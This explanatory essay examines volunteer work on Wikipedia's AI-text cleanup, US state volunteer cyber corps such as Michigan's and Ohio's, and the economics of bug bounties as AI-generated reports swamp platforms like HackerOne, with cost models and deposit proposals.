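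Anyone can restore removed text, but only after reviewing all of it and its sources and fixing any errors, so the work of checking falls to whoever wants to keep the text. This is sensible when someone cares about the subject. But a sound article on an obscure engineer may have nobody to check it once its author has left, and it will then disappear even though nobody found anything wrong with it.

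Wikipedia's volunteers have no similar shortcut for cleaning up after every banned editor. In an opinion piece in the same November issue as Bri and colleagues, the editor M4V3R1CK32 discusses roughly ten people whom Wikipedia had sanctioned for their conduct on articles about Israel and Palestine. Nearly two years later, the Anti-Defamation League complained that many of their thousands of edits were still there, and M4V3R1CK32 replied that cleaning them up was no particular volunteer's job. The edits may have survived because they were sound or because nobody had checked them, and volunteers would have to review them one by one to find out.

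### Wrongful accusations and easy evasion

Some signs of AI writing are much more reliable than others. Hardly any human author begins an article with "Here is your Wikipedia article on". But according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, AI Cleanup's list also includes overuse of "moreover", words such as "breathtaking" and curly quotation marks, and plenty of people write that way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, and several such signs appear in 60% of the AI articles and 5% of the others. An editor who deleted every article with those signs would remove 60 AI articles and 45 human ones. On its speedy-deletion page, Wikipedia sensibly warned against relying on these features alone to decide that a model wrote something.

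The March ban permits AI copyediting, which makes the weaker signs harder to interpret for reviewers, who see only the finished text. An editor can write a paragraph, ask a model to polish it and check the result without breaking the rules, but the paragraph may then contain the same words that models overuse in fully generated text.

In the online discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says he was wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article he had mostly written. He complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee, which dismissed the case, and to the Foundation, which he says rejected it without giving a reason. This is one person's account of a dispute that was still going on, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. But losing an editor like this could harm Wikipedia far more than one bad article would.

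A slightly careful cheat can avoid the obvious signs by deleting the chatbot's opening line and using another prompt to remove words like "breathtaking". Someone whose earlier work has been removed can open a new account, which has no history to base the presumption on. The rules therefore mostly catch careless people. That still saves a lot of work if most AI text comes from people who don't read what they paste, much as ClueBot NG is useful although it catches only crude vandalism.

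Bogus sources are a better test than style because avoiding them takes more effort. Someone who makes sure every source exists and supports the text has done the checking Wikipedia wanted, while changing the style only hides where the text came from. Rules based on bad sources should remain more effective than rules based on style as models improve, though they take reviewers more time to apply. Newer models that search the web may also cite real pages that don't support the text, and reviewers won't catch this with a quick search for the title.

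AI might reduce the work this kind of check takes. The Retraction Tracker, a volunteer tool that The Signpost described in November 2026, finds articles that cite retracted scientific papers and uses a language model to assess whether the passage needs a correction or a warning. It ranks problems by the seriousness of the retraction and the number of readers, and people make the edits. Retracted papers are an easy case because a database already lists them. Checking whether any given source supports the sentence citing it would be harder, but it would help reviewers far more than another list of suspicious words.

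### Have the rules reduced the backlog?

Editors have good reasons to think the rules save time, but nobody has yet published a before-and-after comparison of reviewers' hours or the number of unchecked articles, as Geiger and Halfaker did for reverts.

The sequence of rules suggests that speedy deletion did not bring the load under control, although the load might have been even worse without it. Seven months after speedy deletion began, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quoted an explanation of the March ban, according to which more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and editors "were being overwhelmed". The community widened the speedy deletion rule again in August 2026. According to *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026), the rule now covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and lists more technical signs. Its old title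 specified pages "without human review", so the emphasis has moved from whether a person checked the text to whether a model wrote it.

Speedy deletion still needs an administrator for every page. If volunteers get better at finding AI-written articles while the number of administrators keeps falling, the backlog of pages to delete could grow. Any editor can revert AI text in an existing article, so that work doesn't depend on administrators.

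The effect on newcomers may take longer to appear. Someone unsure of their English may use a chatbot in good faith, unaware of the ban, and find their first article deleted within an hour. Most of the rejected good newcomers whom Halfaker and colleagues examined had also misunderstood the community's norms. Editors could make rejection less discouraging by explaining the rule personally and inviting the newcomer to try again with a source they have read. In the 2012 study, well-meaning newcomers who received a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying, though people who stay longer also have more time to receive one. A personal explanation takes a few minutes, much longer than a click but much less time than checking 20 references.

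## Volunteer cyber corps and emergency response teams

Several American states have organised volunteers to help town halls recover after criminals lock their files. Recovery takes skilled people days or weeks, whereas a Wikipedia editor can undo an attack on a page with one click. A town hall may have only an old backup, and no way of knowing whether the intruders are still in its network.

### What an emergency response team does

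A computer emergency response team (CERT) deals with attacks on computer systems as they happen and repairs the damage. A national CERT also passes on warnings about new threats and coordinates the response when an attack hits many organisations. Volunteer teams mostly do the hands-on work of stopping attacks and repairing systems.

Suppose criminals break into a small town's network and install ransomware, which encrypts the town's files so that the criminals can demand payment for the key. The responders first disconnect the infected machines to stop the ransomware from spreading. They copy disks and logs before changing anything, because these may show how the criminals got in, and the police may need them as evidence. Next they close the way in, look for accounts and programs the criminals left behind, and replace stolen passwords. They restore files only after this, using a backup made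 before the break-in and starting with the files that urgent services such as emergency dispatch need.

If responders restore the files too early, the criminals can get back in the same way and encrypt them again. Wiping the machines too early destroys the evidence. A well-meaning volunteer with poor judgement can therefore make things worse, and a dishonest one would have access to every resident's records.

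### Vetting, call-out and liability

Michigan set up the first state corps in 2013, and its rules show how a state can manage these risks. The Michigan Legislature's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017) requires the state police and the FBI to complete fingerprint-based checks before volunteers start training. Applicants also need two years' experience in information security and a basic certificate, according to the National Governors Association's *Re-Envisioning State Cyber Response Capabilities* (2022). They must pass at least four of five tests, each with 20 questions, a ten-minute limit and a pass mark of 85%. Members must show that their employer supports them and commit up to ten days a year to training and exercises.

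Several promising applicants gave up partway through the tests, but lax vetting had also caused problems. Lansing City Pulse's *Michigan's volunteer cyber corps expands despite critical audit report* says the state auditor found that 35 of the corps' 99 volunteers had not had background checks. Two of the 35 lost their status after failing one. Volunteers who had passed only the skills tests had been joining calls and training sessions.

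An organisation that needs help contacts the state police, who consider whether to open a criminal investigation. If everyone agrees that the corps should help, its manager picks volunteers by skill, location and availability. The state must authorise each deployment in writing, and the deployment lasts seven days unless the authorisation sets another period. A volunteer may decline for any reason.

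Michigan protects volunteers from lawsuits over damage they cause while deployed, as long as they reasonably believe they are acting within their authority, keep to their agreement with the state and are not grossly negligent. The law defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it shows a substantial lack of concern about causing injury. The protection therefore covers an ordinary mistake in restoring a server, but might not cover knowingly skipping the backup to save time. If somebody sues anyway, the state can choose to pay for the volunteer's lawyer. Volunteers are not state employees, and the state accepts no liability for injuries or losses they suffer.

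Ohio put its volunteers under the National Guard, the state's part-time military force. When the governor calls them up, they go on state active duty, which gives them legal protection, pay and the right to take leave from their regular jobs. They train and do preventive work unpaid. The disadvantage is that only the governor can send them to an incident.

Volunteers also need a way to hand over the work. Many public bodies have cyber insurance, and the insurer usually sends a specialist firm, but the paperwork can take valuable time. Wisconsin tells victims to call the insurer and the state's volunteer team at once. In a severe case, the volunteers can start containing the damage and leave when the insurer's firm takes over. Wisconsin also limits its help almost entirely to public bodies, partly so security companies won't complain about a free competitor.

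### What became of Michigan's corps

In March 2015 Michigan's corps had about 30 members and hoped to reach 75. StateTech's *Michigan Aims to Grow Volunteer Cyber Corps* (2015) compared the corps to a volunteer fire department. But the corps could act only if the governor declared a state of cyber emergency, which never happened. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fighting Cyberattacks With Volunteers* (2017) found that it had still not responded to any incident, even though hackers had targeted the state's website the year before.

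The 2017 law removed the need for an emergency declaration, and volunteers began to help. By mid-2022 they had responded to a handful of incidents, the longest of which took two weeks. Membership peaked at just under 100, short of the 200 a state commission had wanted. After a 2019 audit, the state removed dozens of inactive members, which left just over 60.

The corps, now called MiCyberCorps, still exists and is recruiting under much the same entry requirements as before, according to the State of Michigan's *MiCyberCorps* page.

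Burnout doesn't seem to explain why the team lost a third of its members. The team did nothing but train for its first few years, and many of those who left had probably stopped taking part long before the state removed them from the list. The queue model in which overwork drives volunteers out doesn't describe a team whose main problem was giving people enough to do.

### What Ohio and Wisconsin have recorded

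Ohio has published the most detailed figures. Its Cyber Reserve had 80 members in June 2022, 211 in June 2025 and 225 a year later. Its first call-out came in February 2021, after a ransomware attack on a government agency. One reservist who knew the affected network equipment worked remotely with the National Guard for four days and restored the network. Early in 2022, six members spent several weeks on a second incident.

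The Ohio Adjutant General's Department's *Annual Report for Federal Fiscal Year 2024 ~ State Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) lists two more call-outs. In August 2024, three reservists and one National Guard member helped the city of Columbus, which cost $12,225. In February 2025, nine reservists and one Guard member helped another public body find and remove intruders from its network, which cost $28,371. The department credits the second team with saving a $4 million ransom. This may overstate the saving, because many victims refuse to pay and the report doesn't estimate what would have happened without the volunteers. But the work was probably worth the cost even if it only shortened the disruption by a few days.

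The call-outs cost little compared with keeping the reserve ready for them. Ohio spent $1,053,080 on the reserve that year, or about $5,000 per member. The two teams included 12 reservists, so at least 94% of members did not go to an incident. The state spent $987,097 the following year, according to the department's *Annual Report for State Fiscal Year 2026 / Federal Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The report's timeline of events includes no cyber call-out.

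| State corps | Members | Annual spending | Call-outs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Just over 60 in 2022 | Not given | "A handful" by 2022 |
| Ohio | 225 in June 2026 | $987,097 | Two by June 2022, two in the year to June 2025 |
| Wisconsin | 216 in 2022 | Nearly $600,000 in federal grants | Not given |

These membership numbers are not directly comparable, because Wisconsin lets people join without experience and then trains them. Only 62 of its 216 volunteers were qualified to respond to incidents, and another 28 to carry out security assessments. The low barrier has advantages. Whenever an organisation asks for help, the team invites its staff to join, and each mission includes at least one first-time responder. The expensive courses attract volunteers and their employers, although some people take a course and do little else. The National Governors Association considers even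 these people a gain for the state's workforce, though they add little to the team's ability to respond to attacks.

Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* (2025) counts six states with active corps, including Maryland, Louisiana and Texas, but does not report how many incidents any of them has handled. New Jersey launched an unpaid corps in December 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

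None of these sources records how many hours volunteers actually work. Michigan's ten days a year is a training commitment, which excludes time spent responding to incidents and evenings spent studying for certificates.

### Putting a price on the work

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimate that each corps produces $1.4 million to $7.5 million in gross economic value a year, according to Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities*. One corps reported that it had delivered services worth $20.1 million over four years on an annual budget of $1.15 million, according to StateScoop.

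Four years at that budget cost $4.6 million, so the services were worth about 4.4 times what the state spent, a net return of roughly 340%. StateScoop also quotes a return of 747% from Grace Menna, who wrote the Berkeley guidebook, and she may have counted costs differently. Either return would be excellent, but the estimate came from the corps itself, and it measures the value of the services, not the damage they prevented. If a volunteer spends a day on a security review that would have cost $2,000 and the town ignores the advice, the review still counts as $2,000 of service.

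The case is much weaker at the bottom of the range. A corps that cost $1.15 million and produced $1.4 million of value would barely pay for itself, and a small error in the estimate could turn the gain into a loss.

### Teams that don't wait for a governor

After a large cyberattack in 2007, Estonia added a Cyber Defence Unit to its Defence League, a voluntary organisation under the Ministry of Defence. *Taking the Elf Off the Shelf* (Smith, Grzegorzewski and Koven, 2022) explains that the unit brings together specialists from companies and government before a crisis. They train, share warnings and advise organisations on security, and in an emergency the state can assign them to support the national CERT.

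The unit can't force anyone to take part and has no permanent staff, so a region could be left without help. Smith and colleagues think Estonians are willing to serve partly because they live next to Russia and understand the danger. They accept that Americans might be less willing, but still want the United States to create a similar national force. They describe how the unit is organised but don't measure its results.

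Security professionals formed the CTI League in March 2020 to protect hospitals during the Covid pandemic, when losing computer systems would have been especially dangerous. The group did not belong to any one state. A group like this can start work within days because it doesn't need a law or a governor's order, but for the same reason its members lack the immunity that Michigan gives volunteers it deploys. Busy professionals are also easier to recruit during a shared emergency than to keep once it has passed.

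Other schemes offer help all year round. In university cybersecurity clinics, supervised students assess the security of local schools, charities and small utilities in return for experience or course credit. More than 33 American clinics help hundreds of organisations a year. CyberPeace Builders matches volunteers from companies with non-profits. DEF CON Franklin, which grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, works mainly with water and power suppliers. It has also been building rapid-response teams, according to DEF CON's *Cyber Volunteering and Community Defense* (2025).

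By the Berkeley estimates, a clinic is worth between $12,000 and $150,000 a year. At that rate, all 33 would produce between about $400,000 and $5 million a year, while Google alone has invested more than $20 million in American clinics. This comparison leaves out the training of people who may do security work for decades, which is much of the clinics' purpose. But a student who has learned to assess a school's passwords isn't ready to remove criminals from a hospital network, so 33 clinics add much less emergency capacity than 33 response teams would.

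### The case for trusted local networks

The strongest argument for expanding these schemes now is that AI can find and exploit software flaws faster than small organisations can fix them. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known vulnerabilities and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Cleaveland argues that food banks, dentists and rural water utilities can't patch everything on time, and that free software won't help them much if nobody there has time to use it.

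Cleaveland proposes expanding clinics, state corps and corporate volunteering. The proposal also includes shared centres that provide paid security staff at below-market prices, regional networks that link volunteers to those centres, and training so that organisations understand their own risks. The centres could get early access to defensive AI models and use them on behalf of organisations that would never set them up themselves.

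The main evidence for human help is a Cyber Readiness Institute study in which water utilities that worked with a coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those that worked alone. Completing a programme doesn't guarantee that a utility will survive an attack, but the result addresses Cleaveland's main point that small organisations often leave known problems unfixed. The AI test also used known flaws, many of which probably already had a fix. A volunteer who persuades a utility to install such a fix and stays until it works can prevent an attack without discovering anything new.

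Local volunteers may also gain trust more easily. An official in Oklahoma told Government Technology that people already know the volunteers from the petrol station and the grocery store. But Ohio has found that populous regions with more industry attract more volunteers, so rural areas may have fewer people to call, even though they may be easier targets.

Many of the people who argue for volunteer cyber defence also run the schemes, so they know the work well. Cleaveland chairs the national association of clinics, and the Aspen Digital article is by two people who help lead a network of volunteer groups. The article concedes that present programmes are too small and unevenly spread to help every organisation that needs them. The same network's 2025 roadmap, as reported by CyberScoop, concluded that small organisations should share their security duties with "more capable actors" in government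 and business. The network's position therefore supports paid help as well as volunteering.

Australia has no national volunteer force of this kind, and The Strategist's *Australia needs a civilian cyber reserve. State emergency services are the model* proposes one. Australia's state emergency services train volunteers to prepare for and respond to floods and storms. The proposed reserve would work the same way, starting with experts and gradually training others. It would first serve public bodies such as schools and hospitals, and new laws would protect the volunteers and the information they see.

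*Volunteer Cyber Forces to Strengthen Australia's Defence* (Svantesson and Haataja, 2025) examines six places with volunteer forces or related programmes, including Estonia, Taiwan and Ukraine, and concludes that no single model would suit every country. It argues for a broader range of roles, in which people without technical training could, for example, analyse public information or counter disinformation. This would greatly enlarge the pool of volunteers, but it would not produce more people who can restore a network.

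### When every town calls at once

Fire brigades can help one another because most fires are local. The same Ohio report that describes the two cyber call-outs also shows that this kind of help works well for natural disasters. In autumn 2024, Ohio sent 17 Guard members to North Carolina after Hurricane Helene and 40 to Florida after Hurricane Milton. It could spare them because neither storm had caused an emergency of the same size in Ohio.

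A cyberattack can hit every region on the same day. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) warns that an AI-enabled attack might leave no unaffected area to send help. Attackers have already hit many places at once without advanced AI, because towns use much of the same software. In May 2026, according to Cleaveland, a single attack through a flaw in the teaching platform Canvas disrupted more than 8,000 schools, colleges and universities. AI could make such campaigns more common by finding more flaws and automating the work of each break-in.

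Volunteers may also be unavailable during a large attack, because most are security professionals whose employers would want them back. In Wisconsin a substantial share work for counties, cities, villages and schools, the same organisations the team exists to help. If a campaign hits all of them, a volunteer can't reasonably leave their own county's locked computers to repair those of the next. Michigan's requirement for employer support doesn't solve this, since an employer who lends someone for a training day may refuse when the company itself is under attack.

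As a rough calculation, suppose a state has 150 trained volunteers, criminals attack one town in each of its 88 counties (the number Ohio has), and each recovery takes two weeks. The table shows how long the last town waits for a team if teams have three or nine members, the numbers of reservists on Ohio's two latest call-outs.

| Volunteers per town | Wait if all 150 can come | Wait if employers call half of them back |
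|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 9 | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |

In the worst case, 75 volunteers work in eight teams and need 11 rounds to reach everyone. Each volunteer would have to work for about 21 weeks, after agreeing to about ten days a year. Most would leave long before the end. A corps can therefore go years without enough to do and then exhaust its members in a single season, which its average workload would not show.

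### How a small corps could cope

When a campaign uses the same flaw everywhere, defenders can reuse their work. The first team can write down how the criminals got in, what they left behind and how to remove it, and every other town can follow those instructions. If this cuts each recovery from two weeks to one, all the waits in the table halve. AI tools could shorten the work further by searching logs for the same traces. The benefit would be smaller if attackers used AI to vary their methods from town to town, as they can already do with phishing messages.

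Volunteers can also work remotely, as Ohio's first reservist did, so a town could get help from another state or country. Remote work removes travel time but doesn't fix the shortage of volunteers, so it helps much more when an attack hits one state than when it hits the whole country.

Svantesson and Haataja suggest recruiting older Australians so that volunteer corps don't compete with employers. A retired network engineer has no employer to return to and may know the ageing equipment that small towns still use. States could also keep a small paid team for the most serious incidents. Wisconsin has a few full-time National Guard members who support its volunteers, and it can call up more for a long incident. Guard members provide extra staff for longer shifts, but they typically aren't authorised to work on the affected machines.

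Prevention during quiet periods probably helps most, because it reduces the number of towns that need rescuing. If each of the 150 volunteers gave three days a year, and each visit took two people three days, they could visit 75 towns a year. Each visit would take six person-days, compared with at least 30 for a two-week rescue by a team of three. If those visits left half of the 88 towns able to restore their own systems from offline backups, the longest wait in the table would fall from 20 weeks to 10.

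Regular visits would also keep volunteers interested. Government Technology reports that states use assessments and teaching to retain volunteers when incidents are few, and Wisconsin's team was on course in 2022 to spend at least as much time on assessments as on emergencies. New Jersey gave its corps preventive duties from the beginning.

Such visits may achieve less than the calculation assumes. Ohio's volunteers found that local organisations knew less about security than expected, so they had to teach the basics before assessing anything. The reserve began looking for colleges that could take over this teaching. Even after a good assessment, somebody at the town hall has to keep installing updates and testing backups after the volunteers leave. A town with nobody to do this needs a paid technician, perhaps shared with its neighbours, more than another assessment.

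## Bug bounties and their economics

In a bug bounty, an organisation promises money to outsiders, known as bug hunters, who report real vulnerabilities in its software. The organisation pays no rewards until somebody finds a vulnerability, so hunters get nothing for a search that fails. By contrast, a paid technician draws a salary even in quiet months, and Ohio spends about $1 million a year on a cyber reserve that is rarely deployed.

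### Who pays for what

The organisation first publishes what hunters may test and how much it pays. Ethereum, for instance, offers up to $2,000 for a minor flaw in the software behind its cryptocurrency network and up to $1 million for one that could bring the whole network down. Triage includes checking whether anyone has already reported the flaw, because usually only the first reporter gets the reward.

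Many organisations use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which attracts hunters, handles payments and can do the first round of triage. HackerOne charges an annual fee plus usage costs, according to AWS Marketplace. Some reports still need the organisation's own engineers. At the software company Elastic, a typical one takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes, according to the company's *Agents vs. agents*. At Splunk, another software company, triage could take two or three hours, or five or six for a complex case, according to Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*.

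Leaving out the platform's fee, each repaired flaw costs

cost = B + w × (t ÷ p + r)

B is the bounty, w the hourly cost of staff, t the hours to check a report, p the share of reports that earn the bounty, and r the hours to repair a flaw. The table uses invented figures: a $1,000 bounty, staff at $100 an hour, one hour to check each report, and five hours to repair each flaw.

| Reports that earn the bounty | Reward | Triage | Repair | Total |
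|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | $200 | $500 | $1,700 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $2,000 | $500 | $3,500 |
| 0.2% | $1,000 | $50,000 | $500 | $51,500 |

In open-source software, one party often pays the bounty while another handles the report and the repair. If a hunter finds the flaw in the clinic's booking library, a corporate sponsor might pay the $1,000 while the maintainer triages the report and fixes the flaw unpaid in the evenings.

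### When the reward was the main cost

The classic evidence that bounties are cheap is now mainly of historical interest, because it long predates language models that can write reports. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google had spent about $580,000 on 501 Chrome bounties, or $1,158 each, and Mozilla about $570,000 on 190 Firefox bounties, or $3,000 each. Bounty hunters had found roughly a quarter of the patched flaws in each browser's security advisories.

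Each programme therefore cost about $190,000 a year. To match the bounty hunters, a full-time researcher at that cost would have had to find 167 flaws a year in Chrome, or 63 in Firefox. SecurityWeek reported the conclusion that bounties were between two and hundreds of times as cost-effective as hiring experts. The comparison counts the rewards but not the staff time spent on triage, an omission that mattered less when people wrote every report by hand.

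Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found that bounties were cost-effective, using a large set of HackerOne's data, although Ng worked for HackerOne.

Bounties were cheap partly because hunters carried the risk of finding nothing. Most people who earned a reward from Chrome or Firefox earned only one, and hunting typically paid less than a full-time job. By May 2016, more than 2,500 hunters had together earned just over $7.3 million on HackerOne (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016, *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*). That is an average of less than $3,000 each, excluding hunters who earned nothing.

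Bug hunters respond to money. In July 2024 Google raised the top rewards in the main programme for its own products by up to 200%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied the 957 real flaws that 487 people reported to this programme in 2023 and 2024. After the increase, Google received more of the most valuable reports, from both experienced hunters and newcomers. This suggests that cutting rewards to discourage bad reports will also lose a programme some good ones.

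### Why many hunters beat a few persistent ones

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, argue against a company hiring its best hunters and closing the programme to everyone else. The title comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's saying that if enough people look, any bug will be easy for somebody to find. Maillart and colleagues tested this idea on rewards from 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016.

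The model assumes that each further discovery by the same hunter is less likely than the last, by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.6, a hunter who has found one flaw has a 60% chance of reaching a second, a 36% chance of reaching a third and a 1% chance of reaching a tenth. Hunters find the flaws that suit their skills and habits of thought, then start to run out of them.

The observed chances of finding further flaws fell along a somewhat different curve. Within one programme, hunters reached their tenth flaw about 1.4% as often as their first. Those who did had earned about 25 times as much in total, so the expected payoff (chance multiplied by earnings) was only about 35% of that for the first flaw. When Maillart and colleagues counted a hunter's discoveries across all programmes, the expected payoff at the tenth was about 55% higher than at the first, so hunters do better by moving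 between programmes.

Bug hunters are especially likely to switch programmes when a new one opens with easy flaws still to find. Each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Discoveries also slowed as a programme aged, falling to about 40% of the earlier rate by the time it was ten times as old.

Programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many discoveries. The extra hunters may not be the cause, because a famous company with a lot of software attracts more hunters and also has more flaws. An experiment that Laszka and colleagues describe gives more direct evidence that extra hunters find more flaws. Thirty people reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have done so about 95% of the time.

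Effort and luck still vary widely among hunters. Among the most productive hunters in Maillart's study, about two found more than 30 flaws in a programme for every 100 who found more than three. A programme should therefore keep its best hunters interested while continuing to recruit others.

AI could weaken the case for a large crowd of hunters. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, warns that hunters who all use the same leading models will share blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne and has an interest in promoting human hunters, but research on correlated errors in language models supports the warning.

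### When a guess is worth sending

Suppose a hunter has found something that might be a flaw. If finding it and writing the report cost c, and the report has a probability p of earning a bounty B, sending reports like this one pays when

pB > c

If a bounty pays $1,000 and each report takes $200 of effort, a hunter breaks even when one report in five earns the bounty. If AI cuts the cost of a report to $2, the hunter breaks even at one in 500. At that rate, an organisation that takes an hour to check each report spends 500 hours for every bounty it pays.

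This is the worst case the incentive allows, and actual reports are much better. Elastic, for example, rejects roughly 70% of reports at the first stage of its AI triage. Bram Cohen, who created BitTorrent, thinks that even people who send mostly bogus reports must have some real success rate. But he points out in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that a report with a 1% chance of being right was rarely worth writing by hand, whereas it is now worth producing with AI.

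Accurate reports can also overwhelm a programme. If 50 hunters run the same model on the same library and all find the same real flaw, each has a 2% chance of being first. That is ten times the threshold at which a report is worth sending, so all 50 have reason to send one, and the maintainer receives 50 correct reports of the same flaw.

Bug hunters' weak incentive to check their reports was a problem before AI. Laszka and colleagues consider a hunter with 100 suspected flaws, of which, say, 20 are real. The hunter earns 20 bounties whether or not he checks the flaws first, and checking takes time, so it is most profitable to send all 100 unchecked. On Bugcrowd's public programmes, 34.5% of reports were invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. On HackerOne, 54% were invalid until the platform introduced measures to discourage such reports.

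### Making hunters carry more of the cost

HackerOne's Signal requirement restricts submissions to hunters whose past reports were valid often enough. Another measure limits how many reports a person can send in a given period. HackerOne said the two measures together had cut the share of invalid reports to around 25%.

Laszka and colleagues show how an accuracy requirement affects the number of suspected flaws a bug hunter checks before reporting. Suppose a hunter has 100 suspected flaws, 20 of them real, and the platform requires half of all reports to be valid. The hunter has to check 75, which removes 60 false ones and leaves 20 real flaws and 20 false ones to report. The platform then processes 40 reports instead of 100.

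Strict rules against invalid reports make bug hunters spend more time checking their reports and leave them less time to look for flaws, so some will decide that the work no longer pays. Laszka and colleagues therefore expect such rules to reduce valid reports as well as invalid ones. They propose paying hunters extra for accuracy, so that those who can check their reports easily do more checking and nobody has to leave. The extra pay could cost less than the triage it saves, although their evidence comes from a mathematical model, not a trial.

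A reputation requirement mainly excludes newcomers, who have no record. That is a serious loss if most successful hunters earn only one reward, as in the Chrome and Firefox programmes. Volunteer-run projects have adopted such rules anyway. The developers of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, now require a minimum Signal, a reputation score, for vulnerability reports.

Invitation-only programmes exclude even more people. They spare staff from reading strangers' reports, but Maillart and colleagues point out that choosing whom to invite is costly and leaves fewer people looking for bugs. The organisation also loses anyone uninvited who happens to know one obscure feature very well.

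A programme can also require a reproducer, a test that demonstrates the flaw. Ethereum discards reports without one and doesn't reply. If a machine can run each test and a person needs only five minutes to read the result, reviewing 500 reports takes about 42 hours of that person's time, compared with 500 hours at an hour per report. But AI can produce misleading tests, and maintainers reject AI-generated reproducers far more often than others. The requirement also excludes people who can recognise dangerous code but can't build a working attack, and it works badly for flaws that appear only under rare conditions.

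Bug hunters can use AI to find flaws and check the findings by other means. The company XBOW built an AI tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities and topped HackerOne's American leaderboard. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, attributes the tool's success to conventional software that verifies each finding. He advises against relying on a language model to confirm that a flaw exists.

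The most direct remedy is to charge for bad reports. Suppose a hunter pays a deposit d and loses it if the report fails. Sending a report now pays only when

pB > c + (1 − p)d

which is the same as

p > (c + d) ÷ (B + d)

The table shows the result when a report costs $2 to produce.

| Bounty | Deposit | Lowest chance worth sending | Reports for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | None | 0.2% | 500 |
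| $1,000 | $50 | 5% | 20 |
| $1,000 | $248 | 20% | 5 |
| $1 million | None | 0.0002% | 500,000 |
| $1 million | $50 | 0.005% | about 19,000 |

A $50 deposit cuts worst-case triage from 500 hours to 20. A deposit of about $248 would restore the incentive that existed when a report took $200 of effort. Very large bounties attract guessers even with a deposit, so they need a second filter, such as a reproducer.

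An early proposal would have charged testers for the processing of their reports. Laszka and colleagues dismissed it in 2016 as unrealistic because it would drive many people away. Some platforms now do something similar by requiring a deposit. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* uses $100 as an example. Cantina refunds the deposit for honest mistakes but keeps it for spam, AI-generated reports and deliberately exaggerated ones. The refunds are easier on beginners but weaken the deterrent. If Cantina kept the deposit for half of all failed reports, a $100 deposit would deter guessing about as well as a $50 charge on every failed report. The platform Sherlock also requires hunters to stake money on their reports.

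Deposits exclude people who are short of cash, and $100 is a much larger sum in some countries than in others. Google paid hunters in 68 countries in 2023. Cantina takes deposits only in a cryptocurrency, which will also put off some people who could afford them.

Cohen, who supports a $100 deposit, worries that a swindler could set up a bounty for a fake project full of security holes, collect the deposits and never pay anyone. Even an honest programme would gain money by rejecting borderline reports. Ethereum avoids this by having hunters destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency before they submit, so nobody profits from a rejection, but hunters don't get the money back even if they are right.

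### What the platforms did as reports multiplied

Lee (2026) writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that AI-driven reports began to surge on HackerOne in February 2026. By the third quarter, HackerOne was receiving 130% more reports than a year earlier. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or low-quality.

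HackerOne first tightened its Signal requirements and reviewed what its programmes covered and paid. From July it required hunters to verify their identity before reporting to paid programmes, which makes it harder to escape a bad record by opening a new account. It also hired more people and let AI agents close obvious spam and duplicates. The agents now process nearly half of all reports, and a person reviews a closed report if the hunter comments on it.

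These changes seem to have kept the queue under control. In October HackerOne was triaging about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, close to the growth in submissions, and it validated 92% of new critical reports within a day. If people still read half of the reports, they have about 15% more to read than before the surge, and the reports left for them are harder. Lee, HackerOne's vice president of operations, says the share of useful reports is improving but gives no figure, so the published numbers don't show how much of the extra volume was useful.

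Elastic received over 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. At 45 minutes each, reviewing them would take one full-time engineer the whole six months. HackerOne's filter first removes the worst reports, then an AI system built by Elastic examines each remaining one for about $2, and a person makes the final decision. The AI system agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 past reports.

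That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most reports are invalid, so a system that rejected everything would also agree with the engineers most of the time. On a smaller sample of 300 reports, engineers had rejected about a third of those the system recommended accepting. Such a tool is useful for deciding which reports to read first, but a team that let it reject reports unread would probably miss some real flaws.

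A flood of low-quality AI-generated bug reports can hide a valuable one, even at a rich company. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes how this happened to Apple.

Programmes for open-source software have had more trouble, partly because anyone can point an AI scanner at public code. Lee notes that several hunters often scan the same code and send duplicate reports. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April. Google froze its open-source bounty that autumn amid a flood of poorly researched AI-generated reports, according to Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced that the Firefox bounty would continue but demand better and more original reports.

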